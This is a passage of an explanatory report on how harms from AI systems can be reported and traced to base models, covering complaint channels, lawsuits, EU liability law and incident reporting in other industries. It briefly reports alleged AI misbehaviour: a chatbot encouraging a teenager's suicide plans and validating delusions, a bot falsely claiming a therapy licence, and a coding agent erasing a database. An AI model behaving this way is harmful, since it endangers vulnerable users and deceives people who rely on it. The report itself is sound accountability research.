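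| An AI scribe that writes up doctors' appointments (studied in a hospital system) | The hospital system | Comments, the AI's text and the clinician's edits | A kind of error that matters clinically, such as mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule | Feedback to the scribe's maker; guidance for clinicians |
| ChatGPT (speculative) | OpenAI | The conversation and comments | Dangerous behaviour on a wide scale | Return to the previous model; review of internal tests |

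In the loan example, suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants. If the bank treats everyone alike and everyone is equally likely to complain, the group should send about 20% of the reports, so the analyst tests whether its true share is higher. Because reports keep arriving, the analyst will want to test often, but each ordinary statistical test adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% risk in each week's batch, a fair bank would have about a 93% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). Dai and colleagues use a sequential test, which keeps the overall risk at a chosen level despite repeated checks.

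Members of the group might also be more likely to complain. If they were twice as likely as other applicants to report the same treatment, they would send a third of the reports even if the bank were fair. To use the method, the analyst must therefore assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups, and may get a false alarm if the actual difference is larger.

Of the four examples, the scribe is closest to a product built on another firm's model. As a paying customer, the hospital can press the scribe's maker to fix an error. Its clinicians can show exactly what the scribe wrote and how they corrected it, but they can't tell whether a base model or the maker's instructions caused the mistake. If the report form recorded the exact time, the maker could at least look up which model wrote the text.

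These reports differ from the entries in a news-based incident database, which cover any AI system and usually describe a public event. Dai and colleagues mention an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. It describes what the police did with the software rather than a particular failure of it. Such entries can be added up to give the number of news events in each category, but combining reports about one scribe could reveal that it often gets medication schedules wrong, which newspapers are unlikely to cover.

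As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. They expect some people to submit false reports and many others never to learn that they can report. A company that runs its own system could also hide embarrassing findings, while an outside group may lack the power to act on what it finds. For instance, the non-profit Mozilla gathered reports through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendations disproportionately led people to videos they regretted watching, and that the problem was worst for speakers of languages other than English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

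### Complaints to regulators and support groups

In the United States, anyone can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Gizmodo published the texts of some complaints about ChatGPT, along with the month of each complaint and the person's state and age range. One woman believed the chatbot was making her son's delusions worse. She wanted help to stop it and had not found a telephone number for OpenAI. In June 2025, a Florida resident in their thirties complained of emotional harm after prolonged use.

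The FTC records such accounts as people give them, so a complaint is evidence of what someone experienced and believes, and a doctor might explain the same events differently. These complainants could name both the product and the model provider, because OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the models it runs on. The month only narrows down the model version, because OpenAI released and withdrew an update in late April 2025. Someone harmed by a companion app built on another firm's model might be able to name the app but not the firm whose model it used.

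A regulator can receive thousands of complaints without analysing them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau helps individual customers by forwarding complaints to the bank or lender concerned, which must reply. Academic researchers later found patterns of harm in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that followed from such patterns. An AI complaints office modelled on the bureau could get many users an answer and still fail to notice that their products shared a base model.

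Organisations sometimes test a product before they complain. Before the Consumer Federation of America complained to the FTC about chatbots that pose as therapists, it made its own chatbot on Meta's platform and specified that the bot was not licensed to practise therapy, 404 Media reported. The bot still claimed to be licensed in North Carolina and gave a fake licence number. Because the Federation had ruled this out, the fault probably lay with Meta's model or platform, so other people's bots would be affected too. Most individual complainants can't run a test like this, because they didn't write the product's instructions and can't change them.

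Support groups may hear from people who would never write to a regulator. Their case collections can show how a harm develops over months, but not how common it is, because people join when something has gone wrong. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) links chatbots to self-harm and psychosis, and warns that they often validate what users think, which is risky for people with severe psychiatric conditions. Clinicians' accounts like this one have a similar limit, because clinicians rarely see people who had similar conversations and stayed well.

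Some people complain to the provider before they sue. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025. According to Tech Observer, he sued the company in May 2026. If he is right, OpenAI received direct warnings that outsiders could not have known about. A lawsuit is one of the few ways to find out what its staff did with them.

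### What a survey can measure

A survey can reach people who never complain, provided its respondents are representative of the population. The researcher also knows how many people answered, and so can calculate the share who report a harm, which complaint files don't allow. Surveys work much better for common harms than for rare ones.

Mistaken answers can outnumber true reports of a rare harm in a survey, much as false alarms can outnumber real cases when a provider's classifier looks for rare conversations. If 1 in 1,000 chatbot users has been seriously harmed and 1% of the others say yes by mistake, perhaps because they count an answer that merely annoyed them, the survey's estimate will be about 11 times the true rate. If the harm instead affected 10% of users, as losing money after following a chatbot's advice might, the same 1% error would raise the estimate only to about 11%. With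 2,000 respondents, the sampling error would also be small, at roughly 1.3 percentage points either way.

A survey's wording needs as much scrutiny as its sample size. "Has a chatbot upset you?" and "Did you need medical treatment after following a chatbot's advice?" measure different things, though both could appear in a headline as harm. To help trace a fault, researchers would also have to ask for the product and the approximate date, since many respondents won't know which base model the product uses.

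Even a carefully worded survey misses people who have died and people who don't know that AI affected them, such as some job applicants rejected by software. Families can speak for some of the dead, and several families have done so in court.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Complaints and surveys depend on what people choose to say, whereas each side in a US civil case can require the other to hand over relevant documents and can question its employees under oath. A family suing an AI company can use this process, called discovery, to seek the product's safety tests, staff emails and the reasons for a design decision, none of which appear in a usage log.

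Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that year. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family, alleges in *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the claims are wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if the company was not careless. The family also says OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Confirming or refuting that would require evidence beyond Adam's conversations, such as design documents and testimony.

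A complete transcript lets both sides check what the chatbot wrote and what came before it, whereas a complaint to the FTC usually gives one person's summary of the conversation. OpenAI gave transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not read them. OpenAI (2025) said in a December update that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to publish.

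The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued in February, joined Adam's case with 11 others against OpenAI. The Raines had opposed coordination and OpenAI had supported it. The lawyers who requested it expected terabytes of electronic records and argued that their original eight cases involved the same version of the same product, which Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* identifies as GPT-4o. The coordinated cases therefore group alleged harms by model, which complaint offices seldom manage to do. This was easier here because OpenAI makes both the product and the model.

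*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen such suits by July 2026 and that the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years. Growth in the number of suits is weak evidence that the chatbot has become more dangerous, because lawyers advertise, families read about earlier cases, and a death in 2024 may lead to a suit in 2026. Lawyers also have reason to choose severe cases with good records.

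Some suits depend heavily on what executives knew. In September 2026, people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 complaints accusing OpenAI's leaders of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Families of seven other victims had already sued OpenAI for not alerting the police about the alleged attacker. Product tests could not show who at OpenAI discussed the alleged attacker's account or why they decided as they did.

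The San Francisco cases have not yet produced a finding on whether ChatGPT was at fault. According to Mondaq, the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in the Raine case in early 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes litigation still under way. One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. This repetition could be evidence of gradual influence, which a check of single replies would miss. It can't establish that the conversations caused his death, and a court would also have to consider what else was happening in his life.

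### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's lawsuit raised the question of who is responsible when one company's product is built on another company's technology. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

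The main public account of the facts is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether the case could go ahead. At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. No witness had testified and no court had tested the evidence, but newspapers and incident databases can easily mistake the ruling's summary of the allegations for findings.

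According to the complaint, Sewell's parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was causing his problems. If that is right, the therapist would have blamed the wrong kind of product in an incident report. The complaint also alleges that user-created characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and partly on the creator's description. Custom GPTs raise the same question of whether to attribute behavior to the company or the creator.

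Google's alleged role began before the app existed. The app's two founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, which declined to release the language model to the public in 2021. They left that year to form Character Technologies, which later ran its model on Google's cloud computers. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the startup's model.

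In May 2025, the court let Garcia proceed with the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind the decision. They include that the app's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google helped to integrate its models into the app. Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI and was only an investor and service provider. After the ruling, a Google spokesperson told ABC7 News that the company did not create the app "or any component part of it" (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*).

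The ruling is a less direct precedent for ordinary base models, because Garcia alleged a long and unusually close relationship between the companies, with shared staff and technology, while most downstream firms only pay for access to an API. A future court might decide that selling access is too distant a connection. It might equally find such a case easier than Garcia's, because the provider's own model would be generating every reply and nobody would have to prove the model's origin.

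Discovery could have shown how much of Google's technology was in the app, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. None of the court documents disclosed the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). A family has good reasons to settle and avoid years of litigation, but the case ended before a court decided whether Google's technology contributed to Sewell's death.

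### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law will soon address the component question directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start date one day later, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it.

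The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it separately or builds it into something else. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to show that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which is relevant to many of the complaints about chatbots. It does not include discrimination by itself or the loss of data used for professional purposes, so neither the rejected job applicant nor a company whose coding agent erased its database could claim for those losses under the directive.

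The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the product's maker controlled its integration. A base model that a health app reaches through an API would probably count as a component, so a patient harmed by the app could sue both the app firm and the model provider. The provider could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the app's design or from instructions the app firm gave the provider. Each company would have reason to blame the other, so the court would need evidence, such as the results of running the same question through the original model again.

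The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as a manufacturer. Fine-tuning an open-weight model could therefore make a downstream firm the manufacturer of the result, though courts will have to decide how much training counts as "substantial" modification. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

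The rules on evidence could matter as much as those on liability, because discovery is much narrower in many European countries than in the United States. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely (also summarised by EUbusiness).

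A patient whose health app gave a wrong answer about two medicines might use a screenshot and a hospital record to make the claim plausible. The patient could then ask the app firm for its log of the conversation and the model version, and ask the provider for its tests of that version on medical questions. But a defendant can disclose only what it has. If the app firm used zero data retention, the provider may have no copy of the conversation, and the patient would have to rely on the app firm's records.

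Disclosed evidence goes to the parties in the case, so the maker of another health app built on the same model would not automatically learn of the fault. EU countries must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts in cases brought under the directive, and researchers could eventually compare these across products. Cases that end in a settlement, as Garcia's did, leave no judgment to publish.

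## Lessons from incident reporting in medicine, aviation and other industries

Drug companies and airlines must report certain kinds of harm whether or not anybody sues, and an agency can then compare the reports across firms. Adverse event reporting systems, normally run by governments, collect such reports about products already in use. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, traces the American version to Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 people in the 1930s after its maker sold it without safety tests. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it also required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

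Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for two systems with very different purposes, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and the reports that medical device makers must send to the FDA.

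| Design choice | Options | ASRS | Device makers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders or governments, to a company, an agency or a private database | Aviation employees, to NASA | Manufacturers, to their regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
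| How far the failure has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near misses and other safety problems | Injuries and malfunctions |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identities | The regulator knows the company |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, investigation or penalties | Public warnings and anonymised reports | Disclosure, investigation and possible penalties |

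### Learning and blame

Pilots who nearly land on the wrong runway can help others learn from the mistake, but they may not report it if they could lose their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend licences, so it had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). With some exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing information that no other source provided.

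An agency that wants to hold a company responsible needs nearly the opposite design. It must know who the company is and be able to demand more evidence and penalise a failure to report. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both goals, because a design that serves one tends to undermine the other. They suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for employees and a public one whose reports can lead to an audit.

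Copying the design of ASRS doesn't guarantee its results. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA involved the aviation industry in planning ASRS from the start. The agency also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which are rare in AI companies. Wei and Heim also expect competition to make AI developers reluctant to share the technical details that others would need in order to learn from a failure.

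Systems built for accountability can reduce harm too. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have been more careful with data because they knew they would have to report a breach.

Whether to protect reports from use in lawsuits is harder to settle. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if nobody could obtain the report for a lawsuit. But families suing AI companies depend on access to internal documents. A law could protect the report but still let courts obtain the conversation logs and test results it describes. Even so, companies that expect to be sued may write less down, as Wei and Heim warn.

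### Many channels for scattered knowledge

Wildlife collisions with aircraft are among the most completely recorded incidents in these industries. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of those involving commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

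A single reporting channel would have missed some collisions and recorded others in less detail. But AI harms probably can't be reported at a rate as high as 91%. A bird strike often leaves damage or remains that a mechanic can find after the flight, while a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice may have no evidence that software was involved.

Pesticides are a closer match, because they too pass through a long supply chain before they hurt anyone. Those harmed may be farmworkers who handled the chemical or people further along the chain who never bought it. Doctors see the illness, farmers know what they sprayed, and manufacturers know what the product contains. The American reporting network therefore includes workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most state governments and several federal agencies. Wei and Heim describe a five-level chain of systems in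 which local bodies pass reports up to state, national and international ones.

Evidence of harm from a health app is scattered in much the same way. But American pesticide labels must list the active ingredients and a registration number, so a doctor with the container can find out what the patient was exposed to, and an analyst can group illnesses from different brands that share an ingredient. AI products usually carry no such label, so even a reporting network as wide as the pesticide one could collect thousands of injury reports and still have trouble grouping them by base model.

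The downstream firm is likely to hear about a harm first. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency, with some telling more than one. If AI users behave similarly, most complaints would not reach a government hotline unless the companies receiving them had to pass on the serious ones.

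More reporting channels bring duplicate reports and confusion about where to report. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids part of this problem by acting as a single contact point. It takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each to the right agency. A reporting system for AI incidents could work the same way. It could also give each incident a common number, so that a patient's complaint, a hospital's report and an app firm's log about the same injury are not counted as three injuries.

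### Waiting for reports and searching records

Passive surveillance depends on somebody deciding to send a report. The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) works this way for medicines. Manufacturers must report adverse events, and doctors and patients can choose to. The database is public, and Gailmard and colleagues note that researchers have searched it for dangerous drug interactions and rare reactions that nobody had specified in advance.

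Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions were never reported to such systems. As with news-based databases, the number of reports can therefore rise even if harm does not. If publicity raised the reporting rate from 6% to 12%, for example, the number of reports would double.

Compulsory reporting helps, but companies can't report injuries they don't know about. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central programme, because the law requires it. Many of those cases presumably began with a doctor or patient contacting the company. The figure is therefore good evidence that compulsory reporting supplies regulators with information, but it does little to show that manufacturers could identify injuries without other people's complaints.

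Active surveillance means searching existing records for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. The FDA does this through its Sentinel Initiative. Health insurers and other organisations keep their own patient records, run the FDA's queries on them and return summary results. Because the records include people who took a medicine without harm, the FDA can estimate how often a reaction occurs. For example, it could find that 60 of 100,000 people taking one drug had a serious bleed, compared with 30 of 100,000 similar people taking another, a comparison that injury reports alone could not provide.

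The Vaccine Safety Datalink, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, can check for such differences repeatedly as new data arrive, using sequential tests like the one proposed for complaints about a bank's loan algorithm. Someone still has to decide which reactions to look for in the medical records. A passive system can receive reports of a reaction nobody had thought of, and an active system can then count the cases.

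Gailmard and colleagues also describe RADAR, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators that began in 1998 and investigates individual cases. It found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and passive surveillance had missed, and its work led to changes in drug labels.

AI has no equivalent of Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety, and building one would take more than permission to search company logs. An insurer's records often contain both a patient's prescription and a later hospital bill, but they don't show which chatbot the patient consulted. The AI provider may have a record of the conversation and the hospital a record of the injury, with no lawful or practical way to match the two. The best place to start would probably be a hospital's own AI tools, because the hospital could keep the model version and the patient's outcome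 in the same record.

### The reporting odds ratio

Analysts of drug reports often have no reliable count of how many people took each drug, but they can still check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The reporting odds ratio measures this, and it would work equally well for reports about base models.

Suppose an agency has received 1,000 reports, of which 200 name model M. It wants to know whether harm H, say dangerous medical advice, is unusually common among those 200.

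| Invented example | Harm H | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports naming model M | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 | 200 |
| Reports naming other models | *c* = 40 | *d* = 760 | 800 |

Among the reports about M, the odds of harm H are *a*/*b*, or 30 to 170. Among the rest they are *c*/*d*, or 40 to 760. The reporting odds ratio divides one by the other:

(*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = (30/170) ÷ (40/760) ≈ 3.4

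A ratio of 1 would mean that harm H had the same odds in both groups. To see how much chance could have affected the result, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is about 1.21, and calculates its standard error:

√(1/30 + 1/170 + 1/40 + 1/760) ≈ 0.256

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back from logarithms, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.0 to 5.5. The whole interval is above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

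That gives the agency a reason to investigate M, but it doesn't establish that M gives worse medical advice than other models, because M might just be the model that most health apps use. Publicity could also raise the ratio. If 20 of the 30 reports came from people who had just read a news story about M, the ratio without them would be only about 1.1.

The ratio can rise when a model improves. If the provider fixed half of M's other faults, *b* would fall from 170 to 85 and the ratio would double to about 6.7, although users had received no more dangerous advice than before. An analyst can use the odds ratio to look for signals without usage figures but, as Gailmard and colleagues warn, still needs those figures to estimate the size of the risk.

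An agency that checked 50 models for 40 kinds of harm would make 2,000 comparisons. Even if no model differed from the others, about 50 of the intervals would lie entirely above 1 by chance. Analysts therefore need a way to choose which signals to follow up, such as requiring a minimum number of reports and reading the cases themselves.

The method depends on reports that name the base model. If only two in five did so, and the omissions were random, the expected ratio would still be 3.4, but the interval would widen to roughly 1.5 to 7.4. Omissions that weren't random could bias the ratio itself. Suppose 20 of the 30 people harmed by M had used apps that didn't disclose their base model. Leaving out those 20 reports would lower the ratio to about 1.1, and counting them under "other models" would lower it to about 0.7, making M appear safer than its competitors. Collecting more reports with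 the same pattern of omissions wouldn't correct this error.

### Compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles had to report AI incidents before most other AI firms did. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. According to Gailmard and colleagues, such reports allow the regulator to identify software faults quickly and issue timely recall notices.

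The agency's first figures, from June 2022, could also be misleading. They included 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. Many Teslas on the road had such a system, and the cars could send crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer or the police told them. NHTSA warned against comparing companies by their totals, which did not account for the number of vehicles or the distance driven. Two companies could also report the same crash.

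A company can meet a reporting deadline and still leave out the most important fact. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi in San Francisco operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month, and in 2024 it agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

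The order produced records that journalists and voluntary databases could not have collected as consistently, and the penalty shows NHTSA could enforce it. But crashes are easier to check than most chatbot harms. They happen at a known place and time, often with witnesses, video or a police report. A regulator that received a misleading report about a private conversation would need the transcript to find out what the report left out. Robotaxi companies also often develop their own driving software, so they can examine both the vehicle and the system that controlled it. A company whose tutoring product runs on another firm's model could report an incident promptly and truthfully without knowing what caused it.

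### Which fields identify the system and the cause

Whether reports can support this kind of analysis depends partly on what reporters must enter. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form for the OECD. The form keeps 29 of 88 possible fields from four existing frameworks, and only seven are mandatory. A reporter must give a title, a description, supporting material, some personal details, the type and severity of harm, and the AI system's relationship to the incident.

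The OECD's minimum for a report doesn't include the system's name or version, the company that developed or deployed it, the date, or whether the incident was related to the underlying model. Someone could therefore meet the minimum by reporting only that "a homework chatbot" had harmed a child. Perset and colleagues wanted anybody to be able to report, and that is a good reason to accept a report from a parent who doesn't know the model's version. They also expect authorities to make more fields mandatory where that suits the purpose.

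Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed the components of compulsory incident reports. The European Commission has issued a draft form for high-risk AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records a separate template, from November 2025, for the most capable models. Sidhu and colleagues compared the three bodies' approaches, then wrote their own template.

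| | Identifying the system | Identifying the cause |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Name, version and company are all optional | Must say whether the system was, for example, a direct cause or a contributing factor; may add details about data, the model or several systems interacting |
| CSET | Detailed documents, including system cards, model cards and datasheets | Structured categories from the start |
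| European Commission | EU database ID, serial or batch number, and software and firmware versions | Short open questions at first; the root cause can wait for the final report |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Model name and version are mandatory for each system known to be involved | Must describe and select suspected factors, with "unknown" as an option |

The Commission's identifiers would help an investigator find the exact product. The investigator could then trace the base model only if the product's maker had recorded which model each software version used. CSET's documents would give an engineer more information, but the person filing the report may not have them, especially if the model came from another company.

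Sidhu and colleagues' template is the most useful of the four for tracing a fault through several products, because reporters can repeat the model fields for every system involved. It also has a field for the product's setup, including its connections to outside tools. This field matters because AI behaviour is "tightly bound" to context, data and model components (Carnegie Mellon University slides, 2026).

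If everyone had to name the model, a patient might guess, leave the form unfinished or enter the name of the best-known chatbot. It would make more sense to ask the patient for the product and the time of the conversation, then require the app firm to supply the model and version from its logs. Sidhu and colleagues already allow reporters to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The same option for the model's name would let an analyst tell a confirmed entry from a guess.

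The first report often can't state the cause of an incident because reporters rarely know it yet. A company also has an interest in blaming its supplier or its user. CSET therefore recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that aren't clear at the time of the report. The Commission's forms let companies add information later, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report about a systemic-risk model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This might make it easier for companies to report early, although regulators can still act on what is reported.

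### How much reporting to make compulsory

Companies object that compulsory reports would take up their time and overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. Gailmard and colleagues take this objection seriously, and propose two tiers of reporting for AI after reviewing 21 studies of American reporting systems and examining the design of 11 systems. The main developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Downstream firms, users and others could voluntarily report a much wider range of problems.

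Gailmard and colleagues point to the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which began with a narrow set of events and expanded as its systems matured. Starting small gives an agency time to learn how to handle reports before the number grows. They also suggest sending AI reports through existing systems where possible, so that reports of failures in medical devices would go to the FDA and reports of failures in aircraft to the aviation authorities. That would save effort, but it could scatter reports about the same base model among several agencies unless the agencies shared the model's name and version.

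Their division of duties has a weakness when harm occurs in a downstream product. If only the app firm knows that somebody was injured, the model provider can't report it, and the proposal lets the app firm choose whether to do so. Gailmard and colleagues argue that downstream developers are too numerous and varied to regulate easily. But in their own example of a mixed system, the FDA requires reports from medical device manufacturers, importers and facilities that use the devices. A reporting system for AI could similarly require reports from larger downstream firms, or from those whose products give medical advice, and leave small developers in the voluntary tier.

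*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also proposes combining compulsory and voluntary reports, with a separate channel for citizens. Sidhu and colleagues describe later work in which Dixon and Frase argue for compulsory reporting of every incident, however minor, and of near misses. This rule would pick up harms that look insignificant one at a time, but it would also produce a very large number of reports. If near misses were 300 times as common as harm events, the highest estimate Wei and Heim cite from healthcare, 1,000 harm reports would come with 300,000 near misses. At ten minutes each, reading the near-miss reports would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working for a year. A large agency could staff this, but it would have fewer people to investigate the worst cases.

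Evidence from other industries supports clear thresholds more strongly than high ones. When NHTSA left it unclear which documents about safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One insisted that its problems were unrelated to safety and later issued a recall for them. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

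A rule that required reports of "significant harm" from AI would be open to the same evasions. A rule that listed deaths, hospital treatment and the destruction of a customer's data would leave less room for dispute, but less visible harms, such as biased job screening, would be reported only voluntarily.

Reporting in stages would also reduce the burden. A company could report the product, model version, date and apparent harm within a few days, then add the cause after investigating. Wei and Heim think this may suit severe AI incidents, because officials could decide quickly whether they needed to act.

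The thresholds will need revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the measure a threshold is based on, as well as adjust its value. For example, a rule based on the computing used to train a model could exempt a small model that runs inside products with millions of users. Basing the rule on the number of users would cover that model, if someone could count those users. California has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, including biometric data, while keeping the reporting duty.

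## Mandatory incident reports in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a firm must report harm depends partly on how much computing went into a model and partly on what a product is for. A health app built on another firm's model can meet both tests, only one, or neither.

### Two reporting duties

Article 55 covers systemic-risk models, which the Act treats as among the most capable. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model's provider must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and sometimes to national authorities. The article's only deadline, as quoted by act legal, is "without undue delay".

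Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk AI systems, which are products that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the law, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The firm that puts such a product on the market under its own name, often a downstream firm, must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. After a serious incident, the firm must report to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. The Act uses "provider" for both this firm and the developer of a general-purpose model, so "the provider must report" can refer to either company.

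A downstream firm that trains a model further can also become a model provider. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, it does so if the further training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor's account of Composer 2 implies that Cursor's further training used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base model did. By that measure, Cursor is the provider of a new model, and it would have to file Article 55 reports if the total computing passed the threshold for systemic risk. Most firms that fine-tune a model use far less computing than this.

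Both duties depend on the term "serious incident". The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces, begins with "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and requires that it lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
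- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots, which mostly harm people by giving advice that somebody then follows. The item on fundamental rights covers some harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. For example, a CV-sorting tool that unlawfully rejected disabled applicants could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, though somebody would have to notice the pattern first. It is less clear whether a coding agent that erases a company's database has done "serious harm to property".

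The Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses because it requires the damage to have happened. If an app tells a user to take a dangerous dose and a pharmacist intervenes, the app firm has no serious incident to report. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance, describes a serious incident more broadly, as one where a system "causes or may cause" such damage.

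### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

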